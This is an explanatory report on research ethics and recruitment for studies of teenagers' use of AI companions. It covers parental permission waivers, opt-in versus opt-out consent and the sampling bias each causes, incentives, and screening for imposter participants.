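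The main risk in the chat review is that the chats could leak. A questionnaire might record that a girl is unhappy at home, but her chats might name her father and describe what he did. Careful storage could keep this risk minimal, though a committee would be right to ask for details of the storage. The study that assigns children a companion is the hardest to call minimal risk, because the researchers would be the ones exposing them to it.

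In 2003 the Society for Adolescent Medicine, an American professional body, proposed that researchers should presume adolescents competent to decide about minimal-risk studies. For riskier studies, researchers should assess each teenager's ability to decide and consider the result alongside parental permission. Marsh, Mwangome and colleagues describe these guidelines in *Who should decide about children's and adolescents' participation in health research?* (2019) and took a similar approach in rural Kenya. For group discussions with 23 secondary school students aged 16 and over, they planned the sessions with head teachers and relied on the students' spoken consent.

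In those discussions, students and local adults favoured joint decisions for older children, with parents' control depending on how risky a study seemed. Teachers had picked students likely to speak up, so they were probably more confident than average. Still, a typical 14-year-old can decide about a 20-minute survey. She can probably decide about sharing chats she has already written, if someone makes sure she knows who will read them. It is much less clear that she can foresee what four weeks with an AI companion would be like, especially if the team chose her because she is lonely.

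One argument for waiving a parent's permission is that asking for it could expose a private matter about the child. This gives little support for a waiver when a letter about a survey goes to every family in a school, because the letter reveals nothing about any one pupil. The waiver for the dating-violence survey did not depend on this argument either. The committee waived the parent's signature, but Hunt and colleagues still told parents about the survey through meetings, newsletters and letters, and parents could withdraw a child by phone, by email, by returning a form or by telling a teacher.

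Studies of gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers are a better precedent for the chat review. American committees have waived parental permission for some of these studies, because a father asked to let his son join a study of gay 15-year-olds would learn that his son is gay. For some teenagers, that disclosure would be far more dangerous than the research. Revealing a secret AI companion is usually less dangerous, and would most likely lead to an argument and a confiscated phone. But a boy may have told his companion that he is gay before telling anyone else, and a father who learns that the chats exist may demand to see them.

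The assigned companion counts against a waiver, because the researchers would be creating the teenager's secret and asking her to keep it from her parents for four weeks.

The argument that researchers have no alternative to waiving a parent's permission is most convincing for the private chats of current users, because no other source contains them. Some alternatives don't involve parents. Researchers could ask 18- and 19-year-olds about the companions they used at 15, although they would remember the details less clearly, or read public posts, which leave out secretive users. For a survey, opt-out permission gets most of what a full waiver would, so researchers don't need to keep the study from parents. The argument fails for experiments that assign children a companion, because researchers can randomly assign children whose parents agree. The comparison between the groups will still be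 fair, even if those children are not typical.

### Objections and replies

The parental-rights objection is that the four premises leave out parents' responsibility for bringing up their child. Even if the child is perfectly safe, a researcher who wants to publish a paper has no business deciding that her parents needn't know. The objection is strongest when the study touches on subjects that parents care about teaching themselves, such as sex or religion. One reply is that parents hold this authority mainly for the child's sake, and that it shrinks as she approaches adulthood. That seems right for a short anonymous survey taken by 16-year-olds. It is less convincing for the chat review, because the researchers would be reading about the parents too. Dana's father, for example, has his own interest in who reads her account of last night's row.

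The risk objection is that researchers don't yet know how risky these products are for a particular child, and the review committee has never met her. Her mother may know that she harmed herself last spring, which the team would need to know before asking her to reread painful chats. Anyone who wants a waiver has to put another safeguard in the parent's place, and there are three main candidates.

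An **independent advocate** is an adult from outside the team who talks to each teenager before she agrees to take part, and can advise her not to. The advocate has no stake in the results, and may hear doubts that a teenager would hide from the researchers. Half an hour each with 60 teenagers would take 30 hours, which is feasible for a chat study. Few advocates would learn in half an hour that a teenager had harmed herself last spring, so the team would need to ask about recent self-harm directly.

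A comprehension quiz would check in writing what Ruth checked by having Idris explain the study back to her. It supports the premise that the teenager can decide, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A teenager can get every answer right and still regret her decision when she remembers what she wrote in March.

**Notice to parents**, with a chance to opt out, is the best reply to the parental-rights objection, and it suits a whole-school survey well. In the chat review, a notice sent only to the families of chosen pupils would reveal who had been chosen. The team could avoid this by telling every family in the school, before choosing anyone, that researchers may invite some pupils to share conversations with AI. Van Woudenberg and colleagues asked parents about cluster consent, in which parents agree in September to a series of studies on one subject, then hear about each study and can opt out.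 A parent who has agreed to a year of research on "life online" learns little about her own child from any one notice.

On this evidence, a committee can reasonably waive signed permission for the anonymous survey from about 14, as long as parents are told about it and can opt out. For the chat review, I would limit a waiver to 16- and 17-year-olds, to chats they have already written, and to teams that use an advocate, a quiz and a notice to the whole school. Younger teenagers would need a parent's permission unless asking for it would put them in danger. I would always require a parent's permission for the assigned companion. Dana is 13, so under these rules her father would have to sign even for the survey.

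## How does the form of parental permission change the sample?

If a permission letter never reaches a child's parents, opt-in permission keeps her out of the study, while opt-out permission lets her take part if she agrees. So many parents never answer these letters that the rule for handling non-replies often determines participation for more children than their parents' opinions do.

### How many pupils each form keeps

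The figures that researchers quote most often vary from paper to paper. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 11 studies, with response rates of 30–60% under opt-in consent and 90–100% under opt-out. Their source is almost certainly Liu, Cox and colleagues (2017), *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors*, whose abstract counts 15 studies with 104,074 children and gives no such percentages. Van Woudenberg and colleagues put the number of studies at 13. Morgan, Page and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of potential bias when combining routine data linkage*, report ranges of 29–60% and 79–100% from the same meta-analysis. The counts may differ because not every study measured every outcome.

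*Parental consent and adolescent risk behavior research* (Tigges, 2003), an older narrative review, had already reported participation rates of 30–60% with active consent and 93–100% with passive consent. These ranges show the spread across studies, so their midpoints are not averages. The two ranges don't overlap in any version of the comparison.

Koning and van der Rijst also quote participation rates of 55–58% under opt-in and 90–96% under opt-out, from a meta-analysis of 38 American studies of mental health screening in schools by Villarreal, Castro-Villarreal, Peterson and colleagues (2023). The lower figure in each pair is the share of eligible pupils who took part in the first screening, and the higher figure is the rate for a second assessment. Parents may be readier to agree to screening than to a study of chatbots, because screening can lead to help for the child.

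Most of this evidence compares schools that chose opt-in with schools that chose opt-out, and those schools may differ in other ways. *The Impact of Active Consent Procedures on Nonresponse and Nonresponse Error* (Courser, Shamblen and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 14 Kentucky school districts, seven to each form, for a survey about drugs. The response rates were 29% under opt-in and 79% under opt-out, according to *Methods, strategies, and incentives to increase response to mental health surveys* (Bidonde, Meneses-Echavez and colleagues, 2023). That systematic review found no other randomised comparison published since 2007, and rated the Kentucky experiment at high risk of bias. With only 14 districts, one group could have had more engaged parents by chance, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

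The size of the gap also depends on the pupils' age and the researchers' effort. In *How Does Active Parental Consent Influence the Findings of Drug-Use Surveys*, White, Hill and Effendi (2004) assigned Australian schools to opt-in or opt-out permission. Among younger pupils, 60% took part under opt-in and 80% under opt-out, but among older pupils the two forms worked equally well. In *Active Parental Consent in School-Based Research*, Esbensen, Melde and colleagues (2008) obtained opt-in permission for 79% of more than 4,500 US middle school pupils, the same rate that Courser's team reached with opt-out. Opt-in rates that high usually take repeated reminders, which cost money.

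Researchers cannot always choose the form of permission. Alaska and several other American states require opt-in permission for every school survey, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Legal Requirements for Parental Consent for School-Based Surveys* (2025). Kansas has also tightened its parental consent rules, and the Kansas Health Institute (2024) reported that too few pupils there completed the Youth Risk Behavior Survey in 2015 for the state to publish estimates. A team surveying pupils about AI companions in these states would face the same difficulty.

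### What a parent's silence means

Researchers have to count an unreturned form as a yes or a no, although the parent may have meant neither. Ellickson and Hawes (1989), in *An Assessment of Active Versus Passive Methods for Obtaining Parental Consent*, tried opt-in and opt-out forms in two junior high schools while preparing a trial of a drug prevention programme. Almost all parents received the posted packages, but many paid attention only after a further contact. Parents who did not return an opt-out form had usually decided that their child could take part, while most of those who did not return an opt-in form were willing but had not got round to replying. Van Woudenberg and colleagues give the ratio from this study as about ten willing parents for every unwilling one.

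Suppose that 400 of 1,000 parents don't answer. If the ratio of agreement to refusal among them is ten to one, about 364 would have agreed and 36 would have refused. Opt-in permission would leave out 364 children whose parents had no objection, and opt-out permission would include 36 whose parents objected. The ratio comes from two schools in the 1980s and a survey about drugs, so it could be very different for a study that asks for a child's private chats.

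A more recent change in Charlotte, North Carolina, also suggests that most parents who don't reply to permission requests don't object. After a new state law on parents' rights, the school district switched its pupil wellbeing survey from opt-out to opt-in. WFAE's *Most CMS families aren't responding to 'parent rights' permission requests* (2024) reports that 324 families had opted out the year before. After the switch, 36,800 of almost 110,000 eligible pupils had permission. More than 60% of parents did not reply, and just over 90% of those who did said yes. A school board member blamed the low response on the forms, some of which required a pupil's ID number.

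The district also asked for permission to screen almost 21,000 pupils for suicide risk. Fewer than 1% of parents replied, with 159 saying yes and 26 saying no. Children whose parents overlooked the form were left out of the data and also missed a safety check.

A very low refusal rate can also mean that parents never saw the notice. In Project ALERT, the drug prevention trial, the researchers posted a package to parents, sent a reminder postcard a week later, and gave pupils a second copy to take home. *Baseline Nonresponse in Project ALERT* (Bell, Gareleck and Ellickson, 1990) reports that 8.5% of parents refused. The 324 families who refused in Charlotte would be about 0.3%, if a similar number of pupils were eligible that year. Project ALERT gave parents more to object to, because the team tested pupils' saliva for signs of tobacco and marijuana. Even so, the contrast suggests that some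 Charlotte parents who stayed silent didn't know they could refuse. A committee should therefore treat a refusal rate near zero as a reason to check whether the letters arrived.

### Who goes missing

Opt-in permission can exclude half the pupils, and those who remain are not typical. Liu and colleagues found that opt-in samples contained more girls, more younger pupils and fewer African Americans than opt-out samples, and reported less substance use. In Courser's randomised districts, opt-in permission also led to fewer boys, fewer older pupils and lower reported rates of most drug use and antisocial behaviour. Some of the difference in reported behaviour may come from how pupils answer rather than from who takes part, since a boy whose mother has just signed a form about a drug survey may be less willing to admit to smoking.

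Children whose parents refuse seem to differ from children whose parents don't reply. In Project ALERT, the team used school records to compare pupils whose parents had refused with pupils who took part. The two groups had almost the same number of absences, and the refusers' children had slightly higher grades, though the difference could have been due to chance. Pupils who were absent on the day or refused for themselves were at higher risk. They had much lower grades, and later surveys found that they smoked more cigarettes and marijuana. Although 16% of the 7,566 pupils missed some or all of the data collection, the average maths grade was only slightly higher among those who took part (2.41) than in the full group (2.39). Opt-out permission had kept most of the children of inattentive parents in the sample, and opt-in permission would have lost them.

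*Differential Attrition Rates and Active Parental Consent* (1999) describes an American study that collected its first data with opt-out permission but needed opt-in permission for later years. The researchers therefore already had answers from pupils whose parents later refused or ignored the opt-in form. Compared with the original group, the opt-in sample under-represented at-risk youth.

Koning and van der Rijst used a similar design in the Netherlands and reached a different conclusion. Their data came from an alcohol prevention project in two secondary schools. Between February 2019 and February 2020, one school switched to opt-in permission in response to the GDPR, although that law does not generally require a parent's signature for research. Parents could click "agree" or "disagree" in the school's online system, next to other requests such as permission to publish photographs. Of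 691 pupils who had completed the 2019 survey and were not due to leave school, 352 took part in 2020. Older pupils and girls were more likely to be missing, and Koning and van der Rijst conclude that the missing pupils were "not particularly an at-risk group".

The study cannot show that opt-in permission caused these losses. The researchers counted every pupil who missed the 2020 survey as lacking consent, including children whose parents refused or didn't reply, pupils who were absent or had changed schools, and pupils aged 16 and over, who could decide for themselves. Many who were 15 in the first survey would have turned 16 by the second, so the loss of older pupils may partly reflect their own choice. A comparison with the other school, which kept opt-out permission, could have shown how many pupils miss a second survey in an ordinary year, but the paper doesn't report one.

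The conclusion about risk also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. In a direct comparison, the missing pupils drank more, approved of drinking more and reported looser rules at home. The researchers then tested each group of factors in a separate statistical model and put only the factors that stood out into a final model with age and sex. Looser rules at home reached the final model and weakly predicted being missing from the sample, but drinking did not reach it. The model for alcohol use contained only two closely related measures, monthly and weekly drinking, which makes an effect of either hard to detect. The direct comparison still matters for estimating how much Dutch pupils drink, because a sample that loses the pupils who drink more gives too low a figure, whatever the reason for the loss.

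Pupils who reported stricter rules were more likely to stay in the study, which also doesn't fit Koning and van der Rijst's suggested explanation that strict parents were protecting their children from questions about alcohol. Relaxed parents may have paid less attention to the request.

The Dutch results therefore show that the earlier pattern varies, without overturning it. The Dutch sample lost girls, while the Kentucky sample lost boys. In White's Australian study, the form of permission had little effect on estimates of drug use among older pupils, who took part at the same rate under both forms.

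None of this research measured chatbot use, so researchers can't assume which way opt-in permission will skew a sample. It may lose heavy users of AI companions. In Kim's experiment, the parents of young people who preferred the warm chatbot reported poorer family relationships, and a parent who is distant from a child may also miss a letter from school. But well-off parents who read every letter may also have given their child a phone and a companion subscription, which could skew the sample the other way.

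### A worked example

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom use an AI companion heavily. Under opt-in permission, 35% of the heavy users and 55% of the other pupils take part. Under opt-out permission, 90% of the heavy users and 95% of the others do. These rates are invented, but the overall participation, 51% under opt-in and 94% under opt-out, is close to that in real studies.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
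|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who take part (of 200) | 70 | 180 |
| Other pupils who take part (of 800) | 440 | 760 |
| Heavy users as a share of the sample | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Pupils missing | 490 | 60 |
| Lowest possible share in the school | 7% | 18% |
| Highest possible share in the school | 56% | 24% |

The true share of heavy users is 20%. The opt-out estimate is close to that, but the opt-in estimate is almost a third too low. With 510 pupils, the usual margin of error is about three points, so a report based on the opt-in sample would put the share between 11% and 17%, a range that excludes the true value. The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not the bias caused by who did not take part.

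The last two rows give **worst-case bounds**, which do take account of it. Under opt-in, if none of the 490 missing pupils is a heavy user, the share is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. If all 490 are, it is 560 in 1,000, or 56%. Under opt-out, the bounds are 18% and 24%. Calculating these bounds requires no assumption about why pupils are missing. Recruiting 10,000 pupils at the same rates would not narrow them, because their width equals the proportion missing.

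A team can narrow the bounds by defending a more plausible assumption than that every missing pupil is a heavy user. For instance, it might argue that the rate of heavy use among missing pupils is between half and double the rate among participants. The opt-in bounds then shrink to about 10–20%, which barely include the true rate, and the opt-out bounds shrink to about 19–20%. Readers who find this assumption too generous can calculate the bounds under their own.

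Weighting is the more common remedy. If a school has equal numbers of younger and older pupils but more of the younger ones take part, researchers count each older participant more heavily to restore the balance. Suppose that 60 of the 500 younger pupils and 140 of the 500 older ones are heavy chatbot users. If 60% of younger pupils and 40% of older ones take part, and heavy users are as likely to take part as others in their age group, the unweighted estimate is 18.4%. Weighting by age corrects it to the true figure of 20%.

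In the opt-in example, though, pupils are missing because of their heavy use, or because of something associated with it. If heavy users in both age groups take part at 35% and everyone else at 55%, weighting by age moves the estimate only from 13.7% to 13.9%. The older heavy users who took part count for more, but they are still too small a share of the older pupils in the sample. Weighting by sex, ethnicity or family income would help only as far as those traits explain who didn't take part. The researchers would need to know how many pupils use a companion heavily, but a school can't provide that figure because it is what they are trying to find out.

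When some groups drop out of a study more than others, estimates of how two traits are related are often less distorted than estimates of how common each trait is. Bjertness, Sagatun and colleagues (2010), in *Response rates and selection problems, with emphasis on mental health variables*, followed 5,750 Norwegian teenagers from age 15 or 16 and lost 42% of them within three years. Boys, smokers and pupils in poorer health were more likely to drop out. The team then compared the original answers of the full group with those of the pupils who had stayed. The links of smoking and exercise with health were almost the same in both, apart from small differences among pupils from non-Western families.

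This is encouraging for a team that wants to know whether heavy companion users are lonelier, but it doesn't hold if lonely heavy users are especially likely to be missing. Suppose that half of the 200 heavy users are lonely, compared with a quarter of the other 800 pupils. If only 20% of the lonely heavy users and 50% of the rest take part, the sample still contains 70 heavy users, as before. But only 20 of them (29%) are lonely, compared with 25% of the other pupils. The difference has almost disappeared, and the researchers couldn't tell this from their data.

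### Whether opt-out permission is really permission

Opt-out permission produces better samples, but the ethical objection is that a parent who never opened the letter has not permitted anything. The American regulations don't count silence as permission either, and the term "passive consent" doesn't appear in them, as *When passive consent may be the only way* (2010) points out. Bell and colleagues, who used opt-out permission, also warn that parents who do nothing may not understand the consequences.

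Opt-out permission gives parents notice and a chance to refuse, and researchers should describe it that way instead of telling parents that their silence counts as consent. Whether this is enough for a particular study is a separate question.

Opt-in permission also goes against some parents' wishes. If Ellickson and Hawes's ratio holds, it excludes ten children of willing parents for every unwilling parent it protects. But the two mistakes are not equally bad. A child who is left out of a survey usually loses nothing, while a father whose daughter took part against his wishes has a real complaint. At ten to one, opt-out permission does less wrong overall unless wrongly including one child is worse than wrongly excluding ten. It probably isn't worse for an anonymous questionnaire, since the child also has to agree and can skip any question, but it probably is for a year of chats that describe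 a family's arguments.

Reshma Jagsi, an ethics researcher at the University of Michigan, asked in an article from IHPI (2017), the university's health policy institute, whether the extra layer of consent "actually robs adolescents of opportunities to contribute". Also, if lonely pupils are missing from a study that schools and companies use to decide what such pupils need, those decisions may be worse for the pupils the permission form was meant to protect.

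Neither opt-in nor opt-out permission respects parents who can't read the letter, perhaps because it is only in English. Opt-in permission excludes their children, while opt-out permission includes them without the parents knowing. The team has to reach these parents some other way, such as through a translated message or a phone call.

A team can also check what it means when parents in its own study don't reply. Before the survey, it could phone 50 of these parents, chosen at random, and ask whether they saw the letter and whether they object. If five object, the best estimate is that 10% of all parents who haven't replied do, though with so few calls the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. If half never saw the letter, the team should send it again before the survey starts.

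In van Woudenberg's survey, parents of secondary pupils saw a much smaller difference between opt-in and opt-out permission than parents of primary pupils did. The researchers recommend opt-in permission for most studies in primary schools and opt-out permission for standard questionnaires in secondary schools. CalSCHLS's *Parental Consent* sets a similar rule for California's school surveys, with opt-in permission for grades 3 to 6, up to about age 12, and an opt-out letter for middle and high schools. But the Dutch parents were much less comfortable with opt-out permission when a questionnaire asked for identifying information, and they had reservations about a yearly agreement if it covered a child's digital records.

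A study of AI companions could therefore use both forms, with an opt-out survey for every pupil and a separate request for chats that needs a parent's signature. Morgan and colleagues did something similar in Wales, where parents could withdraw their children from a national survey. In 39 of the schools, the survey ended by asking the pupils themselves for permission to link their answers to their medical records. Only 48.7% agreed, and the team found records for about 70% of those, so it could link roughly a third of the pupils. The pupils who agreed were younger and better off, had higher wellbeing and reported less risky behaviour. Asking for the records did not make parents more likely to withdraw their children from the survey.

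The Welsh team could describe who had said no because almost everyone had already answered the survey. In the worked example, an opt-out survey would put heavy users at 19.1% of pupils. If they made up only 13.7% of the pupils who shared their chats, the researchers would see the shortfall and could correct for it by weighting the chats by how much each pupil uses a companion. Weighting by age could not correct for it. Neither method would help with a pupil who deletes the chats about her father before sharing the rest.

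## Which recruitment practices raise participation?

Many parents who don't answer a permission letter would probably have agreed, so researchers can recruit some of the missing pupils without changing the type of permission. Often the letter gets lost or forgotten. An Australian study of teenage drinking, *Mid-Adolescent Predictors of Adult Drinking Levels in Early Adulthood and Gender Differences*, got between 45% and 70% of its forms back from each school. Pupils and teachers said almost all the others were missing because pupils forgot to take them home, show them to a parent or bring them back.

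Most advice on recruitment comes from teams describing what they did, without comparing it to an alternative. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign families or schools to different recruitment approaches. Such an experiment inside a larger trial is called a **study within a trial**. None of the experiments below involved chatbots, and most were about health.

### A website instead of a printed sheet

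*Providing multimedia information to children and young people increases recruitment to trials* (Knapp, Moe-Byrne and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies within British hospital trials for children. Families received the usual printed information sheet, a website with the same content, or both. The websites added short animations and clips of researchers, parents and young people, some of whom had taken part in similar research. Three studies were too small to analyse. The other three, with 1,758 potential participants, concerned minor fractures, short sight and heart surgery.

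Families who got only the website were more likely to join than those who got only the printed sheet, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (95% interval 1.05 to 2.28). If 64 of every 100 families joined after reading the sheet, their odds of joining would be 64 to 36, or 1.78. Multiplying by 1.54 gives odds of 2.74, so about 73 of every 100 families would join with the website (65 to 80 across the interval). The odds ratio therefore does not mean that 54% more families joined.

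The simple totals show a smaller gain, from 63.9% to 68.7%. The fracture trial supplied four-fifths of the children, and its website raised recruitment by only about three percentage points, compared with 13 or 14 in the other two trials. Because it assigned whole hospitals rather than single families to each format, its result was less certain, and the pooled analysis gave it less weight than its size would suggest. A team planning its own study would be wise to expect about five extra participants per 100 families rather than nine.

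Giving families the website as well as the sheet did not help (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.53 to 1.50). That comparison comes from two small studies, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

Neither approach improved how people rated their decisions. Only parents returned enough questionnaires to analyse, and they scored the website about the same as the sheet and the two together slightly lower. The questionnaire asked what people thought of the information and why they had decided as they did, but it didn't test what they understood, so the website may have recruited families by informing them better or just by being more appealing. That matters for research on AI companions, because a film in which a friendly teenager recommends a study could win over a lonely 14-year-old for much the same reasons a warm chatbot does.

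A website like this costs £10,000 to £15,000. If a trial approaches 1,000 families and the website adds 50 participants, each extra participant costs £200 to £300. This might be worth paying in a long experiment, but not in a ten-minute school survey.

### Getting the form home and back

In *Strategies for maximizing consent rates for child dental health surveys*, Glenny, Worthington and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 335 primary schools in north-west England to five ways of seeking opt-in permission for a dental check of 5-year-olds.

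| What the school did | Average share of parents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Sent one letter home with the child (the usual practice) | 57% |
| Sent the letter, then one reminder to parents who had not replied | 63% |
| Sent the letter with a glossy leaflet, and promoted the survey in assembly | 58% |
| Sent the letter, and received £4 for each child whose parent agreed | 54% |
| Posted the letter to parents, with a £50 voucher for the school administrator if 75% agreed | 47% |

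None of the four alternatives clearly beat the single letter. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 15 points, so it could not confirm a gain of six or seven from a reminder. The reminder's true effect could be anything from three points worse to 17 points better. A reminder is still probably the best choice of the four, because it costs little and other evidence also suggests that it helps. *Resending a consent form and information package to non-responders* (Mak, Bulsara and colleagues, 2011) reports that sending a second copy increased the return of vaccination forms in Western Australian schools.

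Posting the letter produced the lowest participation, which is surprising because it doesn't rely on children to remember it. Glenny and colleagues combined posting with the administrator's voucher, so they could not tell which caused the poor result, and seven of the 67 schools assigned to this method dropped out once they knew what it involved. Participation at schools using the same method also typically differed from their group's average by about 20 points, so the person in the school office who chases the forms may matter more than the method.

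Many more pupils complete a survey when it is held in lesson time. In an American experiment that Bidonde and colleagues describe, about 90% of pupils completed a questionnaire in class, compared with 28% of those asked to do it online in their own time. Some of the 90% may have felt unable to refuse in front of a teacher, so a high classroom rate is desirable only if pupils can easily say no.

### Rewards

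Researchers can reward a pupil for returning the form, whether the parent agrees or refuses. Forster, Cornelius and colleagues (2017) tried this in *A cluster randomised feasibility study of an adolescent incentive intervention*, using vaccination forms for 12- and 13-year-old girls in six London schools. In three schools, every girl who returned a signed form had a one-in-ten chance of winning a £50 shopping voucher. In those schools, 87% of girls returned the form, compared with 67% in the other three.

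A larger share of parents gave permission in the prize schools (76% against 61%), and a larger share refused in writing (about 11% against 6%). The prize therefore seems to have prompted both kinds of answer from parents who would otherwise not have replied. This is useful because researchers have to guess what a missing reply means. The prize is also cheap, at an average of £5 per returned form. But the comparison covered only six schools, and one of the schools without the prize had an unusually low return rate, so the real effect on returns may be smaller than 20 percentage points.

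Payment also raises participation, at least among teenagers. *Retaining young people in a longitudinal sexual health survey* describes an American experiment by Martinson and colleagues, who mailed a questionnaire about smoking to 14- to 17-year-olds. The response rate was 74% with cash, 69% with a token, 63% with a prize draw and 55% with no incentive. Girls and younger teenagers remained more likely to answer despite the incentives.

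Pejtersen (2020), in *The effect of monetary incentive on survey response*, studied a group closer to the teenagers that companion researchers want to reach. His 262 participants were vulnerable young Danes aged 11 to 28 already taking part in a project to build up their social networks. He posted them all a follow-up questionnaire and put a €15 supermarket voucher in some of the envelopes. Of those who got the voucher, 76% replied, compared with 43% of the rest. Bidonde and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias, but bias is unlikely to account for the whole 33-point gap.

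Payment achieves less in absolute terms among strangers. Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, invited a random sample of people in England to send in a swab for COVID-19 testing. Among 18- to 22-year-olds, 3.4% did so with no payment, 8.1% with a £10 voucher, 11.9% with £20 and 18.2% with £30. Payment raised the response most among teenagers, young adults and people in deprived areas, which made the sample more representative. New wording in the letters and red text made little or no difference. An extra text message to people who had already signed up added three percentage points.

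### Practices without a fair comparison

*Improving Survey Response Rates from Parents in School-Based Research* (Schilpzand, Sciberras and colleagues, 2015) compares surveys of parents of first-grade children in Melbourne in two successive years. In the second year, the researchers sent a postcard before the survey, put each child's name and the school's logo on the letters, and gave staff graphs of how their class and school were doing. The share of parents who agreed and completed the survey rose from 56% to 71%, and the average response time fell from nearly six weeks to three. However, most of the schools knew the study by then, and the team started earlier in the school year, so the new materials may not explain all of the improvement.

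The extra effort didn't make families more likely to agree to a bigger request. When the team invited some of these families into a long-term study, 65% joined in the first year and 60% in the second. Similarly, in a companion study that recruits in stages, more pupils may answer a survey but no more may agree to hand over their chats.

BRIGHT, a British trial of text messages reminding pupils to brush their teeth, began with a pilot in ten secondary schools. Ainsworth, Marshman and colleagues (2023) report in *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* that 1,090 (41%) of the 2,653 pupils invited, aged 11 to 13, agreed to take part. Parents only had to reply if they objected, so unanswered letters can't explain why the rest didn't take part. Some pupils had no phone, and others couldn't remember their number and weren't allowed to check it at school. Some didn't know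 what "signature" meant.

The BRIGHT team kept what seemed to help, including assemblies, class time for the forms, researchers on site to answer questions, and a thank-you voucher. It dropped a £100 prize draw that pupils didn't seem to care about, and a second two-week wait before pupils could sign up. Forster's prize may have appealed more because each girl knew that one in ten would win. The BRIGHT team also planned to invite whole year groups instead of a few classes, which should produce enough participants but won't reduce selection bias if the same kinds of pupil keep declining.

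One simplification of the consent form went too far. The pilot's form let pupils choose whether researchers could later link their answers to official records. Pupils found the optional boxes confusing, so the team made this permission a condition of joining, and pupils could no longer sign up for the toothbrushing messages without agreeing to the linkage. If a companion study made chat-sharing a condition of answering a survey, its form would have one fewer tick box, but it would lose many of the children researchers most wanted to hear from.

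Monares, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic recruitment and retention for pediatric research*, reviewed 23 studies that tried to recruit under-represented groups, with 5,482 participants in total. They favour community outreach, flexible scheduling and practical help for families, such as childcare and transport. They also give each practice a percentage that looks like a success rate, such as 57% for "multilingual study staff" and 19% for "flyers" among Hispanic participants.

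Most of these percentages are shares of the people who enrolled, not of the people researchers approached. In an invented example, one team with Spanish-speaking staff approaches 300 Hispanic families, and 30 join. Another team uses flyers to approach 300 families, 150 of them Hispanic, and enrols 200, 80 of them Hispanic. The first team's sample is 100% Hispanic and the second's is only 40%, although the second team recruited more than twice as many Hispanic families after approaching half as many.

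Most of the 23 studies combined several practices, so the same participants count towards the figure for each one. The social media figures, 53% for Black participants and about 25% for adolescents, each come from one project. Monares and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on people whom researchers approached but did not enrol, and that they couldn't separate the effects of the practices. Their advice may still be good, since a parent who works shifts can't bring a child to a four o'clock appointment, but we can't tell from the percentages whether offering childcare raises participation more than employing a bilingual researcher.

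*Participant Recruitment Issues in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry Clinical Trials* (Kilicel, De Crescenzo and colleagues, 2023) reviews 13 trials in child mental health using a better measure, the share of people approached who agreed to join. That share was 47% in trials that paid participants and 33% in those that didn't. It was 57% in trials that recruited in several ways and 24% in those that used only one. Both differences could be due to chance, and the trials also differed in many other ways.

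### Recruiting online

Online advertising lets researchers reach teenagers whose schools have refused a study. *Real-Time Exposure to Alcohol Content in Digital Media in Adolescents* describes how one team did this with paid advertisements on Instagram and Facebook and its own posts on TikTok. A board of young people helped refine the pictures and wording. Anyone who clicked saw a short description and a video, then answered 14 anonymous eligibility questions. This approach would be harder in Australia because of its social media ban for under-16s.

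Kilicel and colleagues found that social media reached far more people than clinics did but didn't necessarily enrol more. The cost per click can also be misleading. In an invented example, a team spends £2,000 on advertisements and gets 4,000 clicks at 50p each. If 400 people finish the screening questions, 100 are eligible and 40 of those return a parent's permission, each participant has cost £50. If ten of the 40 turn out not to be teenagers, the cost rises to about £67 for each real participant, not counting the staff time spent identifying the other ten.

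**Imposter participants** are people who fake an identity to join a study. *A call for action on imposter participants* (Ching, Ani and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which up to 68% of researchers suspected imposters in online studies. Money is one motive, and some imposters apply several times under different names. An adult posing as a 14-year-old in an online discussion group is also a danger to the real children.

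Even a few imposters can badly distort results, because they claim whatever makes them eligible. If 50 of 1,000 genuine teenagers confide in an AI companion every night, adding 30 imposters who all claim to do so would raise the measured share from 5% to nearly 8%. AI also makes this deception easier. A chatbot can write a convincing account of a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot, so a fluent written answer is now weak evidence that a teenager wrote it.

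The usual warning signs of fraud include very short answers, a camera that stays off, vague stories and repeated questions about payment. Ching and colleagues point out that many genuine teenagers behave this way, especially if they are neurodivergent, poor or talking about something painful. A team that excluded everyone with two warning signs might remove the loneliest participants along with the frauds. Requiring identity documents would exclude others, such as young refugees who have none.

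Screening applicants before they join is fairer than guessing afterwards which participants were genuine. *Evaluating the Problem of Fraudulent Participants in Health Care Research* (Kumarasamy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) recommends recruiting through trusted organisations, leaving the survey link and any mention of payment out of advertisements, and speaking to each applicant by phone or video. The alcohol study, by contrast, advertised its payment, linked straight to its questions and relied on software to detect bots. Such software may stop an automated script, but not an adult who is willing to lie. Researchers can leave the sum out of the advertisement and still be honest if the information sheet states it before anyone agrees to take part.

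Sharma, McPhail and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research*, suggest asking for something only a real participant would know, such as which hospital they attended. A researcher studying AI companions could ask a teenager on a video call how she starts a new conversation in her app, or what the app does when she hasn't opened it for a few days. An imposter could look up the answers, but probably not without pausing. Speaking to a parent on the same call is a stronger check, but it excludes teenagers who use a companion in secret.

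### When payment becomes pressure

Paying a child £5 to fill in a dull questionnaire gives her a reason to bother, but offering her £100 for a year of her private chats may persuade her to do something she has good reason to refuse. The risk depends on both the sum and what she would give up for it, so a payment that is harmless for a survey can be too large for a more intrusive request.

*Recruitment and retention of adolescents for an ecological momentary assessment* cites research in which teenagers thought £10 an hour was fair for taking part in a long study. According to *Adolescents’ Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research*, younger adolescents called payment vital while older ones saw it as a bonus, and some thought it could look like a bribe. This suggests that £20 puts more pressure to take part on a 12-year-old than on a 17-year-old, who may compare it with the pay from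 a weekend job.

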